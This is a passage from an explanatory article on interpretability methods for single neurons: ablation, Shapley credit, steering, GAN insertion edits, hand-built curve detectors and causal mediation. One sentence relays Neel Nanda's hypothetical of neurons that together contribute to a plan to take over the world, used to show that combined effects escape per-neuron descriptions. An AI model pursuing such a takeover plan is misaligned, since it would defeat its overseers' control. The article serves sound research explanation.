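The tests also miss groups that work across several tokens. In "2+5=", some neurons may read the numbers as they appear and others may add them at the equals sign, but Shilov and colleagues scored and ablated neurons only at the last token. The clustering also places each neuron in only one group at a time, which may split up neurons that work together. Small groups could therefore explain more behaviour than the coverage figure indicates.

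Most of the groups that passed have simple functions. A language model classified 5,281 of them, labelling 42% as completing common phrases and almost 20% as making particular words more or less likely. Only 3% concerned grammar, but those covered 15% of the passages explained by any classified group. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a network may dedicate neurons to a computation when it is frequent and requires a precise answer, as grammatical agreement does. They didn't test this, and their method is more likely to find frequent behaviours.

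### Sharing credit with Shapley values

When neurons overlap in function, removing one at a time gives them too little credit. In the redundant pair, each neuron gets 12 points, which leaves 64 of the 88 points unassigned. Testing each neuron alone gives them too much credit, at 76 points each. Shapley values, from game theory, avoid both errors by averaging each neuron's contribution over every order in which a researcher could add the neurons to a network that lacks them.

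If v(T) is the network's performance with only the neurons in the set T active (out of the n under study), the Shapley value of neuron i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where the sum covers every set T that doesn't include i, and |T| is the number of neurons in T. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the neurons in T come before i. In the redundant pair, g adds 76 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its value is 44. The value of h is also 44, and together they account for all 88 points.

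But the cooperating pair gets the same values, because each neuron adds 12 points if it comes first and 76 if it comes second, which again averages 44. Shapley values therefore divide the credit without showing whether the neurons can replace each other or need each other. Someone who wants to know what happens when one neuron fails should look at the combinations themselves, as Shilov and colleagues did for the "an" group.

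The number of runs also rises quickly, because n neurons form 2ⁿ combinations. Six neurons form 64, so exact values for the "an" group would take few runs, but 40 neurons form about a trillion and 128 form about 3 × 10³⁸. A common shortcut is to sample random orders and average the results. The error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Many of the combinations also leave most of the neurons switched off, which puts the network in states that never occur in normal use.

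### Neurons or learned features

Ablating groups of neurons helps with redundancy, but it doesn't show whether neurons are the right units to group. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) contrasts the search for specialised neurons with the search for meaningful directions across a whole population of neurons. If the superposition hypothesis is right and features are directions, ablating one neuron damages parts of several features and removes none of them completely. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover these directions, so that they can ablate one feature at a time.

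According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the current consensus is that researchers have to move beyond neurons to a sparse set of features. One reason is that features tend to look clearer than neurons. In one experiment, researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and a person who rated neurons and features without knowing which was which gave the features much higher scores.

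Clearer features are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that methods like sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and treats superposition in large language models as unproven. An autoencoder also reproduces activations only approximately, and the part it misses, called the error term, may contribute to the behaviour under study. Neurons have no error term, because the network computes with them directly.

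Arora and colleagues compared the two kinds of unit on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects to choose the most influential units. They then measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. A good set of units had to be small and do well on both measures.

They think that part of the case against neurons came from earlier comparisons that tested the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which are mixtures of many neurons, instead of the neurons themselves. Circuits made from MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from those coordinates, probably because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This gives individual neurons some tendency to take on meaningful roles, and nothing similar favours the output's coordinates.

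The method of choosing units mattered too. When Arora and colleagues used an older attribution method, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than feature circuits. They then used RelP (relevance patching), which treats the network's nonlinear steps as linear around the current input when it computes gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and autoencoder features closed. They used RelP only to choose the units and ran the tests on the original model.

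These results undermine the claim that neuron circuits must be much larger than feature circuits. They are weaker evidence that people can understand the neurons, because a circuit of 200 neurons is small even if the neurons are polysemantic. Agreement may also be an easy case for neurons, if Shilov and colleagues are right about which computations get dedicated neurons. On a question about state capitals, Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and hand-picked 23 that had particularly meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that thorough circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

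### Are most neurons "already clean"?

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, made a stronger defence of neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition, including unit 55 of layer mixed4e, which responds to cats and cars. He now thinks the unit detects V shapes, such as the pointed outline of a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

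The 2020 paper rejected a shared property because of details in the optimised images. Drawn stimuli would be a more direct test. If plain V shapes activate the unit about as strongly as cats and cars do, the new description is probably right. If they activate it only weakly, the V is one of several features that contribute to the unit's response. Cat legs, also on the 2020 list, fit the V description less obviously. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature.

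Cammarata's general explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the first and last uses would call the neuron polysemantic. Superposition would also give one neuron several meanings, but those meanings would be unrelated.

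In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata also reports an audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer language model. The audit counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, his project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

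Mowshowitz finds the work valuable but objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't comparable. A random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons gives a closer comparison. Cammarata now judges about 70% of them to have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. Since the 2023 figure came from the same network, the improvement must come from better tools, a different standard or both. With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the standard is a much bigger source of uncertainty.

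Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2024 work on self-repair and leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he doesn't think the essay significantly changes the overall picture. The disagreement is partly about words. Cammarata would describe a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, but someone deciding whether that neuron is safe to remove still needs to know about all of them.

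A flexible standard also makes it easy to find a phrase that fits a neuron's examples after seeing them. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that most activated random directions in BERT, and people found patterns for most of those directions too. The 90% figure would be stronger evidence if judges had also examined random directions without knowing which were random, or if the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations on new inputs.

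*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) claims that neurons in language models are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. It is a companion study from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works. Shilov and colleagues, also mostly at Goodfire, say that the descriptions predict strong activations. Weaker activations could still have other meanings, and Tigges and colleagues include a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

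Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic rather than Goodfire, provide evidence from neurons' effects on the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its activating texts look unrelated even though it contributes the same word to both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Many neurons that seem polysemantic from their inputs may therefore have a simpler effect on the output.

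The follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. So neurons can be useful without extra training, though a researcher with good labels may prefer to train a classifier.

Nanda has another objection that would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that a combination of neurons may do something that you could not predict from their separate descriptions. He imagines a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The "an" group is a harmless case of this problem. Even from a perfect description of what activates its neuron in layer 14, you could not tell that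 the network can lose that neuron with almost no damage.

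## Edits that force, add or rebuild a neuron's function

An ablation tests whether a behaviour disappears along with a neuron's signal. Researchers can also edit a network in the other direction, by strengthening a neuron's signal or adding one that was absent, and check whether a behaviour appears. With a for the neuron's activation on the current input, there are two simple ways to do this:

- **Forcing:** a ← α · a
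- **Insertion:** a ← k

Forcing, often called steering, multiplies the activation by a chosen number α. A multiplier of 0 is the same as zero ablation, 1 changes nothing, 2 doubles the activation and −1 reverses its sign. Insertion sets the activation to a constant k whatever its original value, so it can switch on a neuron whose activation is 0, which no multiplier can do.

A third edit changes weights instead of activations. The researcher writes the weights by hand, following her account of how the neuron works, and checks whether the rebuilt neuron behaves like the learned one. This tests whether her account is complete enough to reproduce the neuron's behavior.

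### Drawing with neurons

The clearest insertion experiments come from networks that generate images. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generators, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches or bedrooms. Neurons in a generator activate before the image exists, unlike those in a classifier, which respond to an existing image. A generator neuron that is active wherever trees appear may therefore help produce them, or it may only be active in the same places.

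To find candidates, the researchers used a segmentation model, a network that labels each pixel with the object it shows. They compared the area labelled as trees with the area where a neuron was strongly active:

IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

If a neuron is strongly active over 100 pixels, trees cover 150, and the two areas share 50, their intersection over union (IoU) is 50/200, or 0.25. One neuron in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint.

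*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* also switched neurons off, by setting them to 0, in a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off the 20 most tree-specific of the 512 neurons in one layer removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The generator seems to compute parts of the building even when trees hide them.

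Some objects were harder to remove. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 neurons removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator must include chairs because they define a conference room. Redundancy could also explain the result, since switching off 20 neurons may leave enough others to draw the object. One layer of the dining-room generator had 31 neurons that matched tables or parts of tables, and one layer of a living-room generator had 65 for sofas.

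In a related test, researchers zeroed 20 neurons that were active on visible flaws in the pictures. The pictures' FID, a measure of how far they are from real photographs, fell from 43.16 to 27.14, and people judged the edited pictures more realistic in 72.4% of comparisons. As a control, the researchers zeroed 20 random neurons, which left the FID at 43.17 and the preference at 49.9%. By these measures, zeroing 20 neurons doesn't in itself disturb the generator much.

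### Why a door appears on a wall but not in the sky

To insert an object, Bau and colleagues set k to each neuron's average activation where that object appears. They chose 20 neurons for doors and set them to these values at a single position in a picture of a church. On buildings, the edit produced doors whose size, colour and alignment suited the surrounding wall, or sometimes enlarged an existing door. The same edit produced almost nothing in the sky or on a tree.

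*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* repeated the test at every position in 10,000 pictures, but set each neuron to a level it exceeded only 1% of the time. The pattern was the same, and doors were especially easy to add on top of a window.

To find out where the signal went, Bau and colleagues measured how much the edit changed each later layer. The change grew from layer to layer, up to a peak at layer 12. The effect on the last layer they measured was larger near buildings than near trees or sky, so the layers in between must treat the same door signal differently in different surroundings. The researchers leave open how this happens. One simple possibility is a later neuron that needs two signals:

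ReLU(d + b − 5)

Here d is the door signal and b signals the presence of a building. If the edit sets d to 4, the neuron outputs 2 on a wall where b is 3, but 0 in the sky, where b is 0.

The count of door pixels may be inaccurate, because the segmentation model learned from ordinary scenes and might not recognise a door in the sky. The researchers acknowledge that the model can do badly on pictures unlike its training images. The measurements in later layers don't depend on that model, so they are better evidence that the door signal fades.

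The researchers' account suggests that the generator has learned a rule against doors in the sky, but this is less clear. It learned from photographs in which doors appear on buildings, so training would have done little to shape the effect of a door signal elsewhere. The fading could be a by-product of how the generator draws doors on walls.

In either case, a failed insertion doesn't show that a neuron has no role. A researcher who activated the door neurons only in the sky regions of images would wrongly conclude that they can't produce doors.

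### Steering between Dallas and Austin

Arora and colleagues used forcing to test the 23 neurons that they had picked by hand for a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct correctly answers "Austin", which seems to take two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. If separate neurons handle the two steps, changing one step should produce a particular kind of wrong answer.

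The researchers sorted the neurons into six groups: "Dallas" (2 neurons), "Texas" (2), "state" (6), "capital" (6), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3). For each group, they chose a multiplier between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top answer. The top answer changed for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states instead. This is more informative than a wrong answer alone, because a model with general damage would probably not have kept naming state capitals.

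Scaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group by a multiplier between 0 and 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas") in most of the dataset's 50 questions.

The group results are less certain because they come from one question, and choosing a multiplier separately for each group gives several chances to find one that changes the answer. The paper's main text also doesn't compare these groups with random neurons.

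A follow-up by the same team provides a partial control. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, replaced the hand-picking with an automatic method that sorted the influential neurons for the whole dataset into 64 clusters. They then set one cluster at a time to zero. Most clusters had little effect on the top answers to the Dallas question. These were the exceptions they highlighted:

| Cluster set to zero | Model's answer |
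|---|---|
| None | "Austin" 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | "Texas" 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" 52.7%, "Oklahoma" 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | "Austin" 98.4% |

The other clusters are a stricter comparison than random neurons, since every neuron in them had influenced the answer to at least one question in the dataset. The large effects also fit the clusters' labels. Removing the cluster that links Dallas to Texas shifted some probability to a neighbouring state, and removing the cluster that normally suppresses southern capitals made "Austin" slightly more likely. But "Austin" remained the top answer even without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the first step.

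The exploratory post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* compares steering selected neurons in the language model Gemma 2 2B with steering random ones. The author ranked neurons by the difference in their activation between two prompts, multiplied by a gradient. Steering the top 100 shifted a logit by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. This control rules out general disturbance as the cause of the shift, but it does not show that the 100 neurons have any particular meaning. The ranking selects neurons for their estimated effect on the output, and a random neuron usually has almost none.

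### Neurons that can cause a behaviour without normally causing it

A successful edit shows that the edited neurons can produce the behaviour, but not that the network normally produces it through them.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports that the activation of neuron 314 in a generator of kitchen images predicts whether a picture will contain a large window with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the generator often draws large windows while this neuron is inactive. Even if switching it on added a window every time, other neurons would have to produce the windows that appear without it.

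Forcing is somewhat safer than insertion in this respect, because a multiplier can only change neurons that are already active on the input. But an active neuron may still contribute very little to the model's normal answer. If it normally adds 0.1 to the logit for "Texas", multiplying its activation by 40 raises that to 4, which could be enough to change the answer.

To show that neurons normally cause a behaviour, and not just that they can, a researcher also needs to check two things. The neurons should be active in the unedited network when the behaviour occurs on ordinary inputs, and removing them should weaken it. The 20 tree neurons meet both conditions, since they were active where trees appeared and removing them erased more than half of the tree pixels. Some tree pixels remained, so the generator doesn't rely on these neurons alone to draw trees.

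### Keeping activations in their natural range

A large enough activation can make an unimportant neuron seem important. Suppose the residual stream consists of two numbers, the logits of "Austin" and "Dallas", and LayerNorm rescales it to length 3. The stream starts at (3, 0), and one neuron adds 0.1 to the "Dallas" logit for each unit of activation. If the neuron's activation never goes above 5 on real text, it can move the stream only to (3, 0.5), where the "Austin" logit is still much larger. At an activation of 100, the stream becomes (3, 10), which LayerNorm rescales to about (0.86, 2.87), and the model outputs "Dallas". With activations this large, a researcher could get "Dallas" out of almost any neuron that slightly favours it.

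The off-distribution objection to ablation applies more strongly to forcing a neuron's activation, because the forced value may be many times higher than any real input produces.

One remedy is to keep each edit within the range of activations that the neuron shows on real inputs. The door experiments did this by inserting values that the neurons take in ordinary pictures. Multipliers need more care because they can push a neuron outside that range. If a neuron's activation is 2 on the current prompt and never exceeds 3 on any text, a multiplier of 4 sets it to 8. A negative multiplier also changes the activation's sign, and a gated neuron may respond to something unrelated when its activation has the opposite sign. Multiplying a "Texas" neuron's activation by −1 could therefore add a different signal as well as remove the one for Texas.

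Even when each activation stays in its normal range, the combination of activations can still be unnatural. When a researcher switches on door neurons in the sky, each neuron has an ordinary value, but that value doesn't normally occur with sky around it.

Limiting the range of values can also hide a neuron's role. For example, Huang and colleagues swapped only natural values between similar prompts, and no single swap produced the predicted change, possibly because of redundancy.

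Plotting the output against a series of forced values, with the neuron's natural range marked, is therefore more informative. If the output changes within that range, ordinary activations are large enough to produce the effect, at least with the rest of the network in its current state. If it changes only far outside the range, the edit may still show which outputs the neuron promotes, but it provides little evidence of what the neuron does on real inputs.

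### Writing curve detectors by hand

Researchers can also replace learned weights altogether. In *Curve Circuits*, researchers studied InceptionV1's weights to work out how it detects curves, then built a small network to do the same. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one of the researchers set the new network's roughly 50,000 parameters without looking at the original network.

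The algorithm builds curves from simpler shapes. It begins with Gabor filters, neurons whose incoming weights form a small patch of stripes, so that they respond to edges at one orientation. The next steps are:

1. Gabor filters combine into rough line detectors, which the researchers call proto-lines.
2. Proto-lines combine into detectors for lines and for early, simpler curves.
3. Lines and early curves combine into the final curve detectors.

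At each step, a neuron has positive weights from simpler shapes that lie along the tangent of its own shape. For example, a neuron that detects an arch has positive weights from upward-sloping lines on the left of its patch, horizontal lines at the top and downward-sloping lines on the right. When short lines appear in all three places at these orientations, their contributions add up and the neuron fires strongly.

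The detectors for other orientations are rotated copies of the same pattern. Write W_θ(p, ψ) for the weight from a line at position p and orientation ψ to the curve neuron with orientation θ. In an ideal family of detectors,

W_(θ+φ)(R_φ p, ψ + φ) = W_θ(p, ψ)

where R_φ p is the position p rotated by the angle φ. In other words, turning the curve turns the positions and orientations of its lines by the same amount. On a real grid of weights this holds only approximately, because a rotated position usually falls between grid points.

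This symmetry makes setting 50,000 parameters by hand much more feasible. The Alignment Newsletter estimates that it reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. If that reduction applied evenly to the parameters, about 1,000 of them would determine the rest.

The researchers tested the hand-written neurons with drawn curves like those they had used on the original neurons. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-written neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. But unlike the originals, they were not robust to changes in colour and texture.

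The match is strong evidence that the researchers' account of how the neurons detect shape is basically right. A vague account wouldn't be enough to choose 50,000 parameters, and a seriously mistaken one would probably have produced detectors that failed on the drawings. However, the article credits Chris Olah with both the hand-written network and the earliest understanding of how InceptionV1 builds its curve neurons, so the network wasn't an independent rediscovery.

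The match alone also could not show that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm. A detector that compared pixels directly with stored arcs might also respond correctly to drawn curves, without any line detectors. The evidence that InceptionV1 builds curves from lines comes from its learned weights, where the researchers first found the pattern. The hand-written network adds evidence that this pattern is enough to detect plain curves.

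Its failure on colour and texture shows that the account is missing part of the mechanism. According to the article's notes, the network's shape neurons gradually incorporate more sophisticated texture neurons, which may be part of what is missing. Smooth drawings on a plain background hardly test how neurons handle colour and texture, so they make the hand-written neurons look more complete than they are.

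A more demanding test is to replace the learned curve neurons in InceptionV1 with hand-written ones and measure the network's accuracy on photographs. For comparison, the researcher also needs to remove the learned neurons without replacing them. If removal lowers accuracy by 2 points but replacement lowers it by only 0.5, the hand-written neurons recover three-quarters of the loss. Their activations need to be on the same scale as the originals', because later layers were trained on that scale. If removing the curve neurons barely affects accuracy, perhaps because the double curve detectors make up for them, good accuracy after the replacement doesn't show that the hand-written neurons work.

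## What stimuli and ablation each establish about the same neuron

Hand-built networks are also useful for checking the methods themselves, because the researcher already knows what every neuron does. The network below is small enough to work through on paper. Its input x is 0 or 1, equally often, and can stand for the absence or presence of any feature, such as a curve. Neurons a, b and c each equal x, neuron d always equals 1, and the output is

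y = ReLU(d − ReLU(1 − b − c))

When x is 1, the inner sum is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the inner ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. When x is 0, the inner ReLU outputs 1, which cancels d, so y is 0. The output always equals x. Neuron a doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't affect the output.

### Four neurons on paper

When x switches from 0 to 1, the activations of neurons a, b and c all rise from 0 to 1. These three neurons have the same activation on every possible input, so no stimulus can show that the network uses b and c but not a. Neuron d stays at 1, so its tuning curve is flat and it appears unrelated to the feature.

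Ablation gives a different picture:

| Edit | y when x = 0 | y when x = 1 | Effect of x on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a set to 0 or to its mean (0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b set to its mean (0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b and c set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b and c set to their means | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| d set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d set to its mean (1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

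(The results for c alone are the same as for b.)

Someone who zeroed one neuron at a time would conclude that only d matters, although d is the only neuron that carries no information about x. Zeroing b does nothing because c still carries the signal. Replacing d with its mean does nothing because d is constant, but replacing b with its mean has some effect.

Zeroing b and c together reveals their role, because the output is then 0 regardless of x. Setting both to their means also removes the dependence on x, but the output is then 1.

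Shapley values can divide the credit here. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) proves that a neuron that never contributes gets a value of 0 and that interchangeable neurons get equal values. If the effect of x on y is the measure of performance, zero ablation gives d a Shapley value of 2/3, b and c 1/6 each, and a 0. With mean ablation, b and c get 1/2 each, and a and d get 0. Shapley values account for the redundancy between b and c, but they don't determine which replacement value to use.

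### Which claims each method supports

Neuroscientists have names for the two sides of a neuron. According to Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, its receptive field is how the input drives it, and its projective field is how it drives the output. Stimuli test the receptive field and ablation tests the projective field, so they support different claims:

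| Claim | Stimuli | Ablation | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature drives the neuron | Yes | No | The stimuli differ only in the feature |
| Only this feature drives it | In part | No | The stimuli include anything else that might drive it |
| The neuron is necessary | No | Yes | The replacement value does no harm of its own |
| The neuron is sufficient | No | Yes, by ablating other neurons | The replacement values don't supply the signal themselves |
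| The network uses the neuron for this feature | No | No | The researcher combines both methods in one experiment |

The first two claims are true of neuron a, since x is the network's only input, but the other three are false. Neuron b is not necessary by itself under zero ablation. It is sufficient alongside d, because y still equals x after the researcher zeroes a and c. Neuron d is necessary under zero ablation but does not respond to the feature.

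In a real network, the second claim is the hardest to support because a single counterexample refutes it and researchers can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Claims about necessity and sufficiency also need a stated task and measure, since a neuron may be necessary for recognising waterfalls and irrelevant to everything else.

The last claim, that the network uses the neuron for the feature, doesn't follow from two separate experiments showing that the neuron responds to the feature and that removing it harms the network. Suppose a neuron fires for cats and for cars, but later layers use only the car signal. Drawings of cats would activate the neuron, and ablating it would make the network worse at recognising cars, even though the network doesn't use the neuron to recognise cats.

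### Costs and common errors

Testing many neurons with stimuli takes little compute because a single pass through the network gives every neuron's activation. Testing 10,000 neurons on 1,000 drawings takes 1,000 passes. Ablating the same neurons one at a time on 1,000 inputs takes 10 million passes, though the researcher can reuse the outputs of the layers before each neuron. Ablating every pair of these neurons on the same inputs takes about 50 billion passes. Optimised stimuli lose much of this advantage because each neuron needs its own search.

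Grouping neurons greatly reduces the computation ablation needs, and Hayne and colleagues could run all their experiments on a laptop. But the result applies to the group, not to each neuron in it, and a researcher who grouped neurons by their responses would put neuron a in the same group as b and c.

Drawn stimuli also require the researcher to guess in advance what the neuron responds to. Optimised stimuli and ablation don't, but ablation does require choosing which behaviour to measure and which neurons to remove together.

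A stimulus experiment can produce a false positive when the stimuli change something else along with the feature, or when the neuron responds to the feature only in strange images. Someone can also deliberately build a network whose optimised images are misleading. A false negative can occur when the stimuli leave out what the neuron responds to, or show it only in a form that doesn't activate the neuron.

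A typical false positive in an ablation experiment is a neuron like d, whose removal breaks the network without removing any information about the input. False negatives often come from redundancy or from measuring the wrong output, such as overall accuracy when only one class's accuracy drops.

Cancellation can cause false negatives too. In a small network for handwritten digits, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues examined a neuron that was highly active on pictures of a 3 but contributed little to the score for 3. They added up the contributions along its 16,384 paths through the next two layers and found that strong positive and negative ones cancelled out. The neuron substantially raised the score for 9 and lowered the score for 8. Ablating it and measuring only the score for 3 would probably have missed its role.

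The size of a neuron's activation doesn't reliably show how much the neuron contributes to the network's output. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to continue a chaotic series of numbers. They removed many combinations of neurons and calculated what each neuron contributed to the output at every moment. One neuron's activation barely fluctuated, yet its contribution was large because the rest of the network transformed its signal so much.

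### A microprocessor with known workings

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried tuning curves and lesions on a much larger system that people already understood, a simulation of the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had reconstructed the wiring of the chip's 3,510 transistors from microscope photographs. The simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they used as the chip's three "behaviours".

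For the lesion experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still got far enough to draw its first frame. The results were:

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

The 186 transistors whose removal stopped only one game look like "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use. Removing a transistor might stop only one game because that game's opening instructions depend on it. Testing a fourth game could easily change which transistors seem specific to one game.

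For the tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched from off to on and plotted this against the brightness of the pixel the game had just displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the researchers knew that none of the five they show was directly related to it. They think the tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

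These results are strong evidence against inferring function directly from a tuning curve or a lesion, but weaker evidence against the methods compared here.

The tuning curves came from observing games as they ran. Nobody varied brightness while holding everything else fixed, and brightness was an output of the system rather than an input. This method is closer to looking at a neuron's top dataset examples than to testing it with drawings. A controlled input might have separated brightness from the stage of the game.

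The lesions were also unusual because Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. In the four-neuron network, this is like setting b to 1, which fixes the output at 1, whereas setting b to 0 changes nothing. A transistor stuck on may break the chip by sending a wrong signal, even if the chip could work without the correct one.

The measure was also coarse, because it recorded only whether each game drew a frame, and drawing a frame uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording say they would have learned far more from lesions if they could also have controlled exactly which code the processor was running. For example, if the processor did only additions, a lesion that spoiled the sums would be much easier to interpret.

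### Replies to the microprocessor study

Some of the replies propose better lesions. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, argue that the main problem is removing only one element at a time. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders, with 12 inputs describing the screen and six possible actions. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people.

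In tests that removed single elements, the most damaging lesion cut the connection from neuron 0 to itself. Oddly, removing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections, including that one, had little effect.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". One of the inputs excites it, and its inhibitory connection to itself keeps its activity low. If the researcher cuts that connection, neuron 0 becomes too active and the player freezes. A second lesion that cuts the exciting input, or removes neuron 0 altogether, lets the player move again.

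Fakhar and Hilgetag then calculated Shapley values from lesions of many combinations, using 1,000 random orders. Neuron 0 ranked as the most important, and its connection to itself had a high value. The excitatory input to neuron 0, which had seemed unimportant when they removed it alone, had a strongly negative value.

They describe the single lesions as biased, which seems fair if the goal is to find every element that could affect the game. But the single lesion of neuron 0 correctly showed that the intact network can do without it. The neuron's Shapley value measures something different, because it is an average over many damaged versions of the network.

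A better ranking also doesn't fully answer Jonas and Kording's objection that lesions don't explain how a system computes. Fakhar and Hilgetag accept that Shapley values don't reveal what computations an element performs. They used the values to decide where to look, then found the mechanism by studying the connections and activity there.

The NeuWrite West blog post *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests working upwards from small parts. A researcher would set a few transistors to chosen states, observe the output and infer which logical operation they perform, then repeat this with larger modules. Jonas and Kording had not tried this. The method would work on the four-neuron network. The researcher can set b and c to each of the four combinations of 0 and 1, and the output is 0 only when both are 0, so the network computes "b or c".

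However, b and c are always equal on real inputs, so "b and c" describes the network's normal behaviour just as well. The researcher can tell the two descriptions apart only by creating states that never occur in normal use, such as b = 1 and c = 0. NeuWrite West also points out that nobody knows whether the brain has modules like a processor's. Nobody knows whether many trained networks have them either.

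*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) discusses the microprocessor study while asking whether the hardware is the best place to start looking for the processes behind behaviour. This matters in practice for ablation because a lesion is informative only if the researcher measures a behaviour that isolates the process of interest.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees with Jonas and Kording that neuroscientists should test their tools, and proposes testing them on artificial networks. These networks resemble brains more than a processor does, and researchers can observe and change every part of them. However, a trained network doesn't come with a correct explanation to check the results against. Testing two methods on a trained network can show whether they agree, but a network built by hand is better for showing which is right.

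### Changing the feature while holding the neuron still

Jonas and Kording's wish to control the code during a lesion suggests a way to combine the two methods. The researcher makes two inputs, s′ without the feature and s with it, that are otherwise the same. She records how much the output changes between them. Then she fixes the neuron at a value c on both inputs and measures the change again. If the network uses the neuron to pass on the feature, the effect of the feature on the output should shrink:

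shrinkage = [Y(X ← s) − Y(X ← s′)] − [Y(X ← s, A ← c) − Y(X ← s′, A ← c)]

This is more specific than an ordinary ablation because damage that is the same on both inputs cancels out. If an ablation lowers the output from 9 to 6 with the feature and from 4 to 1 without it, the feature adds 5 to the output both before and after the ablation, so the shrinkage is 0. The neuron affects the output, but not by passing on this feature.

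The choice of c still matters. In the four-neuron network, setting d to 0 shrinks the effect of x from 1 to 0 (last column of the table of edits), although d never changes with x. Like a power supply, d is needed for the signal to get through but isn't its source. To avoid mistaking such a neuron for the source, the researcher can set c to the neuron's activation on one of the two inputs. For d, that activation is 1 on both inputs, so the effect of x doesn't shrink.

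### Direct and indirect effects

With c chosen this way, the experiment becomes a causal mediation analysis. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) explain the idea with the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. Some of them take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly through aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a network, the feature corresponds to the drug and the neuron to the aspirin.

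Write A(s) for the neuron's activation on input s. Then

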